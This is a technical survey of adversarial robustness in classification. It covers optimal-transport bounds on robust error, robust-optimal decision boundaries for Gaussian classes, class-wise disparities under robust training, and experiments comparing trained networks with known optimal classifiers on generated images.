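If two inputs from different classes are no more than 2ε apart, an attacker can move both to the point halfway between them. A classifier gives that point only one label, so it gets at least one of the two inputs wrong, which puts a lower bound on the robust error. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, call two such inputs adversarially indistinguishable.

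Now pair off as much of class 1 with class 2 as possible, using only pairs of this kind. If the classes are equally common and a share m of each can be paired, every classifier has a robust error of at least m/2. The unpaired share, 1 − m, is an optimal transport cost, meaning the lowest total cost of reshaping one probability distribution into another by moving probability around. Here moves of up to 2ε are free, and every longer move costs 1 per unit of probability. With Dε as this cost, the result is

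lowest robust error = ½ (1 − Dε)

The pairing argument proves only that the error cannot be lower. For the other half, choose any set A and let the classifier pick class 2 within ε of A and class 1 everywhere else. Class 2 inputs inside A are then safe, and so are class 1 inputs more than 2ε from A. The robust error is therefore at most

½ [1 − P2(A) + P1(within 2ε of A)]

where P1 and P2 are the classes' probabilities. A classical theorem by Strassen guarantees that the best choice of A brings this down to the floor set by the best pairing. Bhagoji and colleagues proved the equality first, and Pydi and Jog gave a shorter proof based on Strassen's theorem. For attacks not limited by a distance, Dohmatob shows that the corresponding formula may give only a lower bound. It is exact for distances under which any two points have a midpoint, as in ordinary Euclidean space.

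The formula depends only on the data, so it applies to every classifier. Bhagoji and colleagues also computed the floor for samples of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Robustly trained networks did worse than the floor, by a margin that grew with the budget and was especially large on CIFAR-10. But a floor computed from a finite sample tends to be too low, because a classifier can fit a sample better than the whole distribution.

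### Where the robust-optimal boundary lies

For two Gaussians with the same centre, we can work out the best boundary exactly. Suppose that the classifier picks class 1 between −b and b, with b larger than ε. The attacker can push out every class 1 input that lies more than b − ε from the centre and pull in every class 2 input that lies less than b + ε from it. Increasing b slightly saves the class 1 inputs at b − ε and gives up the class 2 inputs at b + ε. At the best b, the gain and the loss balance:

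p1(b − ε) = p2(b + ε)

Without an attacker, this is the familiar condition that the two densities are equal at the boundary. Taking logarithms gives

(b − ε)²/σ1² − (b + ε)²/σ2² = 2 ln(σ2/σ1)

This is a quadratic equation in b, and its larger solution is

b(ε) = [ε(1/σ1² + 1/σ2²) + √(4ε²/(σ1²σ2²) + 2(1/σ1² − 1/σ2²) ln(σ2/σ1))] / (1/σ1² − 1/σ2²)

*A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives a version of this formula that also allows for unequal class frequencies. At ε = 0, it reduces to the Bayes-optimal boundary.

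The balance condition finds the best interval centred on zero, and Theorem 7 of Pydi and Jog shows that no other classifier does better under attack. The proof pairs each class 1 input in the tails, beyond b − ε, with a class 2 input 2ε further out, which is possible because class 2 has heavier tails. It also pairs every class 2 input within b + ε of the centre with a class 1 input no more than 2ε away. There are as many pairs as there are errors that the interval makes under attack. Any classifier under attack makes at least one error on each pair, so none can make fewer errors than the interval.

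Their Theorem 8 extends the result to unequal means. The robust-optimal rule still assigns a single interval to the compact class, but each end has its own balance condition. In the example with centres 5 apart, these conditions give the boundary points 1.07 and 1.15.

In the running example, with a common centre, σ1 = 0.01 and σ2 = 1, the formulas give these values:

| budget ε | robust-optimal boundary | its clean error | its robust error | robust error of the Bayes-optimal rule |
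|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 0.01 | 0.040 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 3.7% |
| 0.031 | 0.061 | 2.4% | 3.8% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 0.130 | 5.2% | 9.2% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 0.331 | 13% | 24% | 63% |
| 1 | 1.04 | 35% | 48% | 85% |

At a budget of 0.1, moving the boundary from 0.030 to 0.130 cuts the robust error from 55% to 9.2% and raises the clean error from 1.3% to 5.2%. The pairing argument explains why 9.2% is the limit. Nearly all class 1 inputs lie within 0.03 of the centre, so they can be paired only with class 2 inputs within about 0.23 of the centre. These make up 18% of class 2, and the minimum robust error is half of that, or about 9%.

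When the attack budget ε is small compared with σ2, the robust-optimal boundary is close to b(0) + ε, where b(0) is the Bayes-optimal boundary. It leaves room for the whole attack on top of the three standard deviations it would leave without one. In a related result, Frank proves that every one-dimensional problem in which both classes have densities has a robust-optimal rule made up of intervals each wider than 2ε. In a narrower interval, every point would be within ε of an edge, so an attack could move any of them out. Such a rule therefore gives the compact class either more than 2ε of space or none.

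### What determines the price

Moving the boundary from 0.030 to 0.130 assigns two more strips, each 0.1 wide, to class 1. The density of class 2 there is about 0.4, so the strips contain about 8% of class 2, or 4% of all inputs. Misclassifying these inputs accounts for nearly all of the rise in clean error. The accuracy lost to robustness therefore depends on how much of the spread-out class lies near the compact class, and hardly at all on how thin the compact class is. If σ2 were 10 instead of 1, the same budget would raise clean error by about half a percentage point, and robust error would be just under 1%.

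Frank also gives a general bound on this loss of accuracy. If no boundary point moves by more than ε, and the two rules have the same number of intervals, the clean error rises by at most 4εMK, where M is the number of intervals assigned to one class and K is the highest value of either density, weighted by class frequency. The bound is too loose to be useful for very thin classes. In the running example, K is about 20, so the bound allows a rise of 800 percentage points, while the actual rise is 3.9.

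The compact class can lose much more accuracy if it is rare. Frank states that the interval from −b(ε) to b(ε) is optimal for every budget whenever the weighted density of the compact class has the higher peak. This is true when the classes are equally common but can be false otherwise. Suppose that only 10% of inputs come from the compact class, with σ1 = 0.01 and σ2 = 1 as before. At a budget of 0.1, the best interval has a robust error of 16%, while a rule that always picks class 2 has a robust error of 10%. That rule misclassifies every input from the compact class, but it has the lower robust error once the budget exceeds about 0.057.

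Several rules can also share the lowest robust error but differ in clean error, so a designer who looks only at robust error has no reason to prefer the one with the lower clean error. In one of Frank's examples, 10% of inputs come from a class spread evenly between −1/4 and 1/4, and the other 90% come from a class spread evenly over the rest of the interval from −1 to 1. At a budget of 1/8, always picking the common class gives a robust error and a clean error of 10%. A rule that picks the rare class between −1/8 and 1/8 has the same robust error, but its clean error is 5%.

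### Equal variances and the slope of the density

For two equally common classes with round Gaussian distributions of equal variance, the boundary that is most accurate without an attacker is also most accurate against one whose Euclidean budget ε is below half the distance between the means. This is a special case of Dobriban and colleagues' result for classes with a shared covariance. Pydi and Jog also reach it in one dimension, using a pairing that shifts part of one class by 2ε towards the other. If the means are 10 apart and the standard deviations are 1, an attacker with a budget of 1 raises the error from about 3 in 10 million to about 3 in 100,000, and no other boundary has a lower error under that attack.

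When the variances are equal and the budget exceeds half the distance between the means, the attacker can make the two classes look identical, and guessing becomes optimal. The robust error of the Bayes-optimal rule exceeds the lowest possible robust error only at these budgets. Dohmatob uses equal variances as an example of such a gap without stating this condition. With unequal variances, no finite budget makes guessing optimal, because some inputs from the wider class are always too far out for the attacker to disguise. In the running example, when the budget equals the standard deviation of the wider class, the lowest robust error is 48%, still below the 50% error of guessing.

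García Trillos and Murray (2020), in *Adversarial Classification*, explain when the boundary moves by following it as the budget grows from zero. If class 1 lies to the left of the boundary point b and class 2 to the right, differentiating the balance condition gives the speed of the boundary:

db/dε = −[p2′(b + ε) + p1′(b − ε)] / [p2′(b + ε) − p1′(b − ε)]

where p′ is the slope of a density. At ε = 0, the top line is the slope of the two densities added together. The bottom line is positive, because class 2 overtakes class 1 at b. The boundary therefore starts to move downhill, towards places where there are fewer inputs of either class. This makes sense because a weak attacker can flip only the inputs right next to the boundary, so the best defence is to put the boundary where few inputs are.

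If the classes have equal variances and are equally common, the slopes of their densities cancel at the midpoint and the boundary does not move. If one class is more common, the total density slopes down towards the rarer class, and the boundary moves in that direction. In the running example, both densities fall away from the centre, so the boundary moves outwards at a speed of almost exactly 1.

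García Trillos and Murray work through a case with less extreme variances. Class 1 has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and class 2 has mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The Bayes-optimal rule assigns the interval from −2.57 to 1.24 to class 1. By their formula, the right end initially moves outwards by 0.73 per unit of budget, and the left end by 2.6. At a budget of 0.5, the interval runs from −3.92 to 1.68.

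The boundary can move much further than the attacker can move an input. For two Gaussians with a common centre and a small attack budget, it moves about (σ2² + σ1²)/(σ2² − σ1²) times the budget, a ratio that grows without limit as the variances become equal. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, a budget of 0.1 moves the boundary from 1.05 to 2.53. In that case, however, there is little accuracy to lose, because even the Bayes-optimal rule has a clean error of 48%.

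The differential equation provably gives the best classifier only for small budgets, because intervals can merge or disappear as the budget grows. Frank shows that in one dimension the balance condition holds at every budget if the densities are continuous, so one can list all the points that satisfy it, form the possible sets of intervals and compare their robust errors.

### The effect of more dimensions

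In more than one dimension, the curvature of the boundary also matters. If a class 1 region is a ball of radius R, the surface at R − ε, from which the attacker can just push inputs out, is smaller than the surface at R + ε, from which the attacker can just pull inputs in. The balance condition of García Trillos and Murray includes this difference. For a ball in k dimensions it becomes

p1(R − ε) × (R − ε)^(k−1) = p2(R + ε) × (R + ε)^(k−1)

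where p1 and p2 are now the densities at those distances from the centre. The larger outer surface makes it costlier to expand the ball, so curvature pulls the boundary inwards while the slope of the density pushes it outwards. For the round Gaussians in 500 dimensions whose points lie near radii of 1 and 1.3, the two effects nearly cancel. The boundary starts at 1.134 and moves outwards at only 0.09 times the rate at which the budget grows.

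García Trillos and Murray show that as the attacker's budget rises from zero, the boundary initially moves as it would under a penalty on its length, with each stretch weighted by the density of inputs there. The robust-optimal boundary therefore tends to be shorter and smoother than the Bayes-optimal one. Their proof that the moving boundary stays optimal in higher dimensions assumes, without proving it, that the equation for its motion has a smooth solution. Frank proves a form of smoothness for budgets of any size. Any robust-optimal classifier has an equivalent version in which the region of class 1 is a union of balls of radius ε, and another in which the region of class 2 is. Spikes and slivers too thin to hold such a ball can therefore be removed from either region without reducing robust accuracy.

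More dimensions can also greatly reduce the accuracy lost by making a classifier robust. Suppose both classes are round clouds in k dimensions with the same centre, and σ1 = 0.01 and σ2 = 1 in every direction. The next table gives the best spherical boundary against a Euclidean budget of 0.1, calculated from the condition above.

| dimensions k | Bayes-optimal radius | best radius at ε = 0.1 | its clean error | its robust error |
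|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.130 | 5.2% | 9.2% |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.139 | 0.48% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 0.053 | 0.146 | 0.04% | 0.20% |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.184 | below 1 in 10¹¹ | about 1 in 2 billion |

In all four rows, the attacker can flip the entire compact class if the classifier uses the Bayes-optimal radius. By ten dimensions, the defender can remove this weakness with almost no loss of accuracy. The chance of a class 2 input falling within a small distance r of the centre shrinks roughly as rᵏ, so the region reassigned from class 2 to the compact class contains almost no class 2 inputs.

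Extra dimensions reduce the accuracy lost by moving the boundary away only if class 2 spreads out in them and class 1 does not. Directions in which the classes have the same distribution don't change this loss.

### When a robust classifier exists

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) do not assume Gaussian classes in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. They scale the inputs to lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. Their Theorem 2.1 states that if some classifier has a robust error of at most δ, at least one class must have at least 1 − δ of its probability in a very small set. The volume of that set is at most e^(−nε) times the volume of the region the classifier assigns to the class.

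If an attack can move an input by up to ε, an input is safe only if it lies more than ε inside the region that the classifier assigns to its class. In high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its edge. With 3,072 dimensions and a Euclidean ε of 0.1, the safe part is less than 1 in 10¹³³ of the region's volume. A class with most of its inputs in such a tiny set is called concentrated.

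Thinness can bring the Bayes-optimal boundary close to a class, but no robust classifier would exist without some concentration of this kind.

Concentration alone is not sufficient, since two classes might concentrate on the same small set. Theorem 3.1 of Pal and colleagues therefore also requires the classes to be separated. If each class has at least 1 − δ of its probability in its own set and at most γ of it within 2ε of the other classes' sets, then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. The distance 2ε appears here for the same reason as in the transport formula. This bound is looser than that formula, though. In the running example at a budget of 0.1, the bound is about 34% even with well-chosen sets, whereas the true minimum robust error is 9.2%.

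One of their examples has a concentrated class and a spread-out class on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. Inputs in class 1 are equally likely to be at any distance up to 0.1 from a fixed point, measured along the surface. Class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly. An earlier impossibility theorem for data on a sphere gives no useful bound here, because it depends on the highest density of a class and the density of class 1 has no upper limit.

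Pal and colleagues put the boundary at the edge of class 1's region and describe the resulting classifier as robust. It makes no errors on clean data, but an attack with a budget of 0.05 can cause half of class 1 to be misclassified, and a budget of 0.1 is enough for all of it. Class 2 is hardly affected until the budget is close to a quarter of the way around the sphere, because in high dimensions nearly all points spread evenly over a sphere lie about that far from any given point.

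The space between the classes is therefore almost empty, and the boundary can be moved to a better position within it. In 100 dimensions, moving it from 0.1 to 0.6 would leave every class 1 input at least 0.5 away from the boundary. By direct calculation, the robust error at a budget of 0.5 would be below one in a million, and the added clean error would be far too small to measure.

In another of their examples, the loss of accuracy does not vanish as the dimension grows. Inputs lie in a cube whose coordinates run from −1 to 1. Class 1 fills a thin slab that is narrow along the first axis, and class 2 fills one that is narrow along the second. If both slabs are 0.01 thick, each class's standard deviation along its narrow axis is about 200 times smaller than the other class's along that axis. Even so, some classifier has a robust error of at most half the thickness plus 2ε, which is 10.5%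 for a perturbation budget of ε = 0.05. The errors come from the region where the slabs cross, and making the slabs thinner or adding dimensions that both classes fill evenly doesn't shrink the 2ε term.

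## Which class is easier to attack, the compact one or the spread-out one?

In the simplest model, the compact class is easier to attack if the classifier is optimized only for accuracy, and the spread-out class is easier to attack if it is optimized for robustness. The compact class should be easier in the first case because the optimal boundary lies close to it. The second case fits research on fairness in robust training, where the class with the larger variance is harder to classify and suffers more when a network is trained to resist attacks.

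### The case for the spread-out class

*To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies two equally common Gaussian classes with means θ and −θ, where every entry of θ equals η. The compact class has standard deviation σ in every direction, and the spread-out class has Kσ, with K > 1. The paper considers only linear classifiers, which have a flat boundary. The best linear classifier weights all coordinates equally, which leaves only the threshold to choose.

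Their Theorem 1 gives the clean errors of the most accurate linear classifier:

compact class: Φ(A − K√(A² + q))

spread-out class: Φ(−KA + √(A² + q))

Here A = 2η√n / ((K² − 1)σ), n is the number of coordinates, and q = 2 ln K / (K² − 1). Because q is positive, the spread-out class always has the higher clean error.

Theorem 2 describes the linear classifier with the lowest robust error when an attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε, where ε is smaller than η. The worst attack moves every coordinate of an input by ε towards the other class, which has the same effect as moving the class means closer together. The best defence therefore uses the threshold that would be most accurate if η were replaced by η − ε. Compared with the classifier that is most accurate without an attack, it has a lower clean error on the compact class and a higher one on the spread-out class.

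The gap-division rule for distant classes explains why the threshold moves away from the compact class. The robust threshold first gives each class a clearance of ε, then divides the rest of the gap in proportion to the standard deviations. The compact class had the smaller share of the original gap, so it gains more from the guaranteed ε than it loses from the smaller remainder.

### One pair of classes, four thresholds

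Suppose the compact class has mean −1 and standard deviation 0.1, and the spread-out class has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5. This is the model of Xu and colleagues with one coordinate and K = 5. The table compares four thresholds, calculated from the two densities, for an attacker with a budget of 0.3.

| threshold chosen for | distance from compact mean | clean error, compact | clean error, spread-out | robust error, compact | robust error, spread-out |
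|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal clean errors | 0.33 | 0.04% | 0.04% | 37% | 0.3% |
| lowest clean error | 0.37 | 0.01% | 0.06% | 24% | 0.4% |
| equal robust errors | 0.53 | almost 0 | 0.17% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| lowest robust error | 0.59 | almost 0 | 0.23% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

The most accurate threshold is 0.37 from the compact class's mean and 1.63 from the spread-out class's mean. Without an attacker, the spread-out class has the higher error, as Theorem 1 requires. An attack of size 0.3 raises the error on the compact class to about 25% but leaves the error on the spread-out class below 0.5%, because 0.3 is three standard deviations of the compact class and only 0.6 of the spread-out class. In this example, the compact class becomes the easier target once the attack size exceeds about 0.06.

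Choosing the threshold for robustness moves it to 0.59 and cuts the robust error on the compact class from 24% to 0.2%. On the spread-out class, the clean error rises from 0.06% to 0.23% and the robust error from 0.4% to 1.3%, so this class is now the easier one to attack. In the model of Xu and colleagues, the spread-out class always becomes the easier one to attack, because the robust errors of the robust-optimal classifier follow the formulas of Theorem 1 with η − ε in place of η. Even so, the average robust error falls from 12% to less than 1%.

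Restricting the classifier to a single threshold matters little here. The unrestricted optimal classifier has a second boundary point 0.54 from the compact mean on the far side, which adds about one percentage point to the robust error on the compact class. The same pattern appears when the classes share a centre and no linear classifier is useful. In the running example with standard deviations of 0.01 and 1, defending against a budget of 0.1 lowers the robust error on the compact class from 100% to 0.2%, but raises the robust error on the spread-out class from 10% to 18% and its clean error from 2.4% to 10%.

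*Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) compares three of the four thresholds in this model, all except the one for equal robust errors. It proves that, within limits on ε and K, these three always follow the order in the table. Equalising clean errors helps the spread-out class by reducing the compact class's clearance, which raises the compact class's robust error in the example from 24% to 37%.

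Xu and colleagues wanted classifiers to have equal clean errors and equal robust errors across classes. A single threshold cannot achieve both in the example, because equal clean errors require a distance of 0.33 and equal robust errors require 0.53. Equalising only the robust errors raises their average slightly, from 0.75% to 0.98%.

### When one class is rarer

A gap between classes can also arise without any difference in covariance. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, gave two Gaussian classes the same covariance matrix and made one class R times as common as the other. In one dimension, the robust-optimal threshold lies on the rarer class's side of the midpoint, at a distance of

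σ² ln R / (d − 2ε)

where d is the distance between the means. A larger budget shrinks the denominator and pushes the threshold further towards the rarer class.

Suppose that both classes have a standard deviation of 0.5, their means are 2 apart and one class is nine times as common as the other. Choosing the threshold to resist perturbations of up to 0.3 raises the rarer class's clean error from 7% to 11% and its robust error from 20% to 27%. For the common class, both errors fall by about half. Robust training therefore further harms the class that was already easier to attack, whereas it protects the more easily attacked class when the variances differ and the classes are equally common.

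Hu and colleagues distinguish this effect from the accuracy that both classes lose when a robust classifier ignores fragile features, as in the earlier two-feature example. In one of their examples, all features have a standard deviation of 1. Four have means of 1 and −1 in the two classes, and 48 weaker ones have means of 0.5 and −0.5. One class is 7.4 times as common as the other, and the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.75. The most accurate linear classifier misclassifies less than 0.1% of each class. The robust-optimal one ignores the 48 weaker features and misclassifies half of the rarer class but less than 0.1% of the common one.

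### Class gaps in image networks

CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each class, so class frequency cannot explain the gaps that Xu and colleagues found there in 2021. They trained one network on ordinary images and another on attacked ones, with a budget of 8/255 per coordinate. These are their results for the two classes with the lowest clean errors after ordinary training and the two with the highest:

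| class | clean error, ordinary training | clean error, robust training | robust error, robust training |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |
| ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |

Robust training widened the gap in clean error between cats and cars from 9.5 to 28.7 percentage points. After robust training on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, robust error ranged from 38.8% for the digit 1 to 73.7% for the digit 8.

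The growing gap fits the two-Gaussian model if we assume cats are the spread-out class. This simple model also predicts that clean error on the compact class will fall, but every class in CIFAR-10 got worse. Xu and colleagues account for this by adding many features whose class means are smaller than the attacker's budget. Giving up these features raises the error on both classes, and they prove that it rises more on the spread-out one.

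These measurements cannot show which class was easier to attack before robust training. The ordinary network had a robust error of 100% on every class, so the budget was too large to reveal any difference. Measuring distances to the boundary avoids this problem. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, proposed plotting the share of each class that is correctly classified and lies further than τ from the boundary, for many values of τ. A network's exact boundary is too complicated to compute, so they bounded the distances from above with attacks and from below with certificates, which guarantee that no smaller change can alter the answer. In almost all the cases they studied, some groups of images were closer to the boundary than others. Testing the covariance account requires distances like these, but also a measure of how much each group varies.

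Robustly trained networks rank classes in a stable order of accuracy under attack. In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) tested four training methods against five attacks on CIFAR-10. In all 20 combinations, cats had the lowest accuracy under attack and cars the highest. The gap between the best and worst classes was about 6 percentage points on MNIST and reached 80 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

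More recent results show much the same order. *GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) compared 17 robust CIFAR-10 networks using a lower bound on the Euclidean change to an image needed to alter the network's prediction. The average bound was lowest for cats in 13 networks and for dogs in the other four. *FERD* (2025) still describes large gaps between classes as an inevitable result of making networks more robust.

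Shah and colleagues also conclude that more robust networks treat classes less equally, because the absolute difference between their best and worst classes tends to be larger. But these networks also score higher overall, and their inequality relative to the average is lower. The paper's Gini coefficient, which measures this relative inequality, is between 0.10 and 0.15 for the five networks with the highest average scores and between 0.19 and 0.33 for the five with the lowest.

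### Variance or similarity?

A stable order suggests that something in the data makes cats vulnerable, but it may not be their variance. Tian and colleagues found that attacks mostly make models mistake an image for one of a similar class, such as a cat for a dog, and almost never an animal for a vehicle.

Few studies of accuracy gaps between classes measure variance directly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, measured it in robust CIFAR-10 networks, using the features in the layer before the output. They found no apparent correlation between a class's variance and its accuracy under attack. Accuracy did tend to be lower for classes that were closer, on average, to the other classes.

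They also trained robust networks on cats and four other classes. Cats had the lowest accuracy under attack of the five classes when the other four were animals, and the highest when the other four were vehicles. The cat pictures were the same in both tasks, so their variance alone cannot have made them hard to defend.

Lee and colleagues prove that, in the two-Gaussian model, both the error on the spread-out class and the gap between the two classes' errors shrink as the means move apart. In the example with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5, increasing the distance between the means from 2 to 3 lowers the spread-out class's robust error under the best threshold from 1.3% to 0.004%. Differences in distance can therefore easily hide an effect of variance, especially with only ten classes to compare.

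Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* that ImageNet classes with lower accuracy on clean images have more variable features. This agrees with Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues, but it doesn't cover adversarial attacks. It is also unclear whether the variance causes the low accuracy, since a network that learns a class poorly may produce scattered features for it.

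Neither measurement of variance directly shows whether a thin class lies close to the boundary. Both describe features that a network has learned, while the attacker's budget limits changes to pixels. They also reduce a class's spread to a single number that depends mostly on its widest directions. For example, a class with variances of 4 along its length and 0.01 across its width has a total variance of 4.01. Making it ten times thinner lowers the total only to 4.0001, although the optimal boundary could then lie almost ten times closer.

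## What happened when optimal and trained classifiers were attacked on the same images?

Robustly trained networks classify cat photographs poorly under attack, but we can't tell whether a much better boundary around cats exists, because the true distribution of cat photographs is unknown. To get around this problem, Richardson and Weiss generated realistic images from distributions they had defined themselves, so they could compute the optimal classifier exactly and attack it on the same images as trained classifiers. They posted their experiments in 2020 and published them in a journal in 2021. In a 2023 survey of 77 papers on data and robustness, Xiong and colleagues found that most theoretical work relied on much simpler artificial data, such as mixtures of a few Gaussians.

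### Images with a known optimal classifier

Richardson and Weiss started from the MNIST digits and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "eyeglasses". They made 12 two-class tasks from CelebA, each separating faces with a given attribute from faces without it, and three more from pairs of MNIST digits (0 and 6, 2 and 7, 4 and 5).

The researchers fitted a separate mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) to each class. The face models had 10 factors per component and one component for every 1,000 training images, and the digit models had 6 factors and 25 components. They then sampled images from these models and used them as their data. The optimal classifier compares an image's density under the two models.

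In the symmetric version of each dataset, the noise in every component of both classes has a standard deviation of 0.01. This meets the equal-noise condition of Theorem 2, so the optimal classifier should be robust even though the classes' covariance matrices differ.

These images are fairly close to real ones. Richardson and Weiss trained networks on symmetric faces and tested them on real photographs. Their accuracy, averaged over five attributes, was only about 5 percentage points lower than that of networks trained on real photographs. For smiling, it was 85.6% compared with 89.5%.

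For the asymmetric version, they added broad "outlier" components with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The paper's main text and appendix describe these outliers differently. According to the appendix, each class has one outlier, centred on the dataset's average image plus a shift. The two classes' shifts point in opposite directions along the eigenvector with the 50th-largest eigenvalue, an axis on which the images vary relatively little.

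If the appendix is right, the asymmetry is between components of the classes, not between the classes as a whole. Outliers that are equally common in both classes add nearly the same variance to both covariance matrices, so the matrices need not become more different. But each class's component of ordinary images is now very thin compared with the other class's outlier component, so both classes should be vulnerable. Once an attacker has pushed an image far enough off its own component, only the two outlier components matter, and the optimal classifier picks the class whose outlier component has the nearer centre. Most images lie roughly midway between the two centres, so a small further push can determine which class it picks.

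### The effect of the data

Richardson and Weiss attacked the optimal classifier by taking small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the evidence shifts fastest towards the other class, until the decision changed. They recorded the Euclidean length of the total change. These are the averages for three tasks:

| task | symmetric data | asymmetric data |
|---|---|---|
| male / female | 3.3 | 0.9 |
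| smiling / not smiling | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| digits 0 / 6 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

The outliers made the optimal classifier roughly four to six times easier to fool. On the symmetric data, the changes needed to fool it were visible and altered the image in meaningful ways.

The symmetric results also agree with the theory. In the male/female data, the average distance from an image to the nearest component surface of the other class was 6.2. When the noise is small, the optimal boundary is at least half that far away, or 3.1. The attack on the optimal classifier needed a distance of 3.3, which is close to that minimum.

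The asymmetric results are weaker evidence about real images, because Richardson and Weiss built the asymmetry into the data themselves. A picture drawn from an outlier component is an average image with heavy noise added, which is unlike anything in CelebA or MNIST. In the digit data, such pictures lie at a distance of about 14 (0.5 × √784) from the outlier's centre, so in practice none falls within 0.5 of an ordinary digit. The optimal boundary runs close to the digits only because the Gaussian formula assigns some density to places where no outlier image would ever appear.

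### The effect of learning

The symmetric data allow a cleaner test because each of the 15 tasks has a classifier with 100% accuracy and a boundary far from the images. If a trained classifier is fragile on these tasks, the fragility comes from how it learned.

Richardson and Weiss trained three kinds of classifier. The first was a small convolutional neural network, a type of network that scans an image with small filters and was then the standard choice for image recognition. The other two were support vector machines (SVMs). A linear SVM picks the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes. An RBF SVM (for "radial basis function") keeps some of the training images and lets them vote on a new image x:

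f(x) = Σ αi yi exp(−‖x − xi‖² / 2w²) + b

Here xi is a stored image, yi is its class (+1 or −1), αi is a learned weight and b is a constant. The sign of f is the predicted class. The width w sets how quickly a stored image's influence falls as the input gets farther from it.

The table gives the average Euclidean change that fooled each classifier on five of the symmetric datasets.

| task | optimal | convolutional network | linear SVM | RBF SVM |
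|---|---|---|---|---|
| smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| digits 0 / 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| digits 4 / 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The trained networks classified 98% to 100% of unattacked images correctly on every task. On these three face tasks, however, their boundaries were closer to the images than necessary, so an attacker could fool them with only about a quarter of the change needed to fool the optimal classifier.

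The networks failed much less severely on digits, where they achieved 62% and 70% of the optimal distance. Richardson and Weiss correctly conclude that the networks failed on all their symmetric datasets, but the size of the failure depends heavily on the task.

The linear SVM did worst, although it also classified every unattacked image correctly and explicitly maximises its margin. Its flat boundary cannot follow the curved surfaces on which the classes lie, so even its widest possible margin is narrow. The RBF SVM, whose boundary can curve, reached 61% to 90% of the optimal distance.

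The network's 0.86 on symmetric smiling faces is almost the same as the optimal classifier's 0.8 on asymmetric ones. Poor learning and unequal variances can therefore produce similar fragility, and a network's fragility alone is not enough to determine which of them caused it.

### More data, larger networks and adversarial training

Neither larger networks nor more training images improved robustness on the five face tasks Richardson and Weiss tried. They could generate as many images as they liked, so they trained networks on up to a million. They also varied the number of filters in the first layer from 4 to 32 and the number of layers from 10 to 20.

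Even a million training examples may be too few to learn a robust classifier. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) describe a setting in which a robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but learning a robust one takes exponentially many examples. They also found that the amount of training data was the main factor in robust performance on datasets such as CIFAR-10.

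That result does not fully explain the networks' failure here. The RBF SVMs learned much more robust boundaries from the same data, so the kind of learner also matters. More data may help mainly when a model is trained for robustness, because training only for accuracy does little to move a network's boundary once it classifies every example correctly.

Richardson and Weiss tried training networks for robustness with TRADES, a method that had won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. Its parameter β sets how much accuracy to give up for robustness. Of the four values they tried (0, 2, 5 and 10), only one produced a robust network, and that network was considerably less accurate than both the optimal classifier and the RBF SVM.

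The data can't be blamed for this loss of accuracy, as it might be with real images, because the optimal classifier was both perfectly accurate and robust. But Richardson and Weiss tested only one method with four settings, on networks that were small even at the time, so their experiment is not enough to judge adversarial training as it exists today.

### Real photographs

Richardson and Weiss found the same ranking when they trained the three kinds of classifier on real CelebA photographs for five attributes. The networks and linear SVMs were easy to fool, while fooling the RBF SVMs usually required visible changes to the image. The ranking also held for classifiers trained on ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as birds and cats.

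Nobody knows the optimal classifier for real photographs, so these results cannot show how much of the networks' fragility was avoidable. The RBF SVMs also traded accuracy for some of their robustness. They were less accurate than the networks on all five CelebA attributes, by 0.3 to 5 percentage points, and about 7 points less accurate on average on CIFAR-10. Richardson and Weiss acknowledge that real classes may have unequal variances, in which case the classifiers could simply represent different compromises between accuracy and robustness.

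Less accurate classifiers are not automatically more robust, though. On CIFAR-10, the linear SVMs were 25 points less accurate than the RBF SVMs and still the easiest to fool.

The generated tasks were also easier than the real ones. Networks classified nearly every symmetric face correctly, while their accuracy on real faces ranged from 86% to 100%, depending on the attribute. Fitting a separate thin model to each class seems to have removed most of the overlap between classes. Real photographs may not allow a classifier as accurate and robust as the optimal one for the symmetric data.

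Training on synthetic images might itself make networks more vulnerable. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) found that networks trained on synthetic images were significantly more vulnerable than those trained on real ones, especially when they learned from labelled examples. This cannot fully explain Richardson and Weiss's results, because their networks were also easy to fool after training on real photographs.

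### How robust were the RBF SVMs?

An attack gives only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, so the small distances found for the networks are solid evidence of fragility, while the large distances found for the RBF SVMs are weaker evidence of robustness. No theorem supports the SVM results, unlike those for the optimal classifier.

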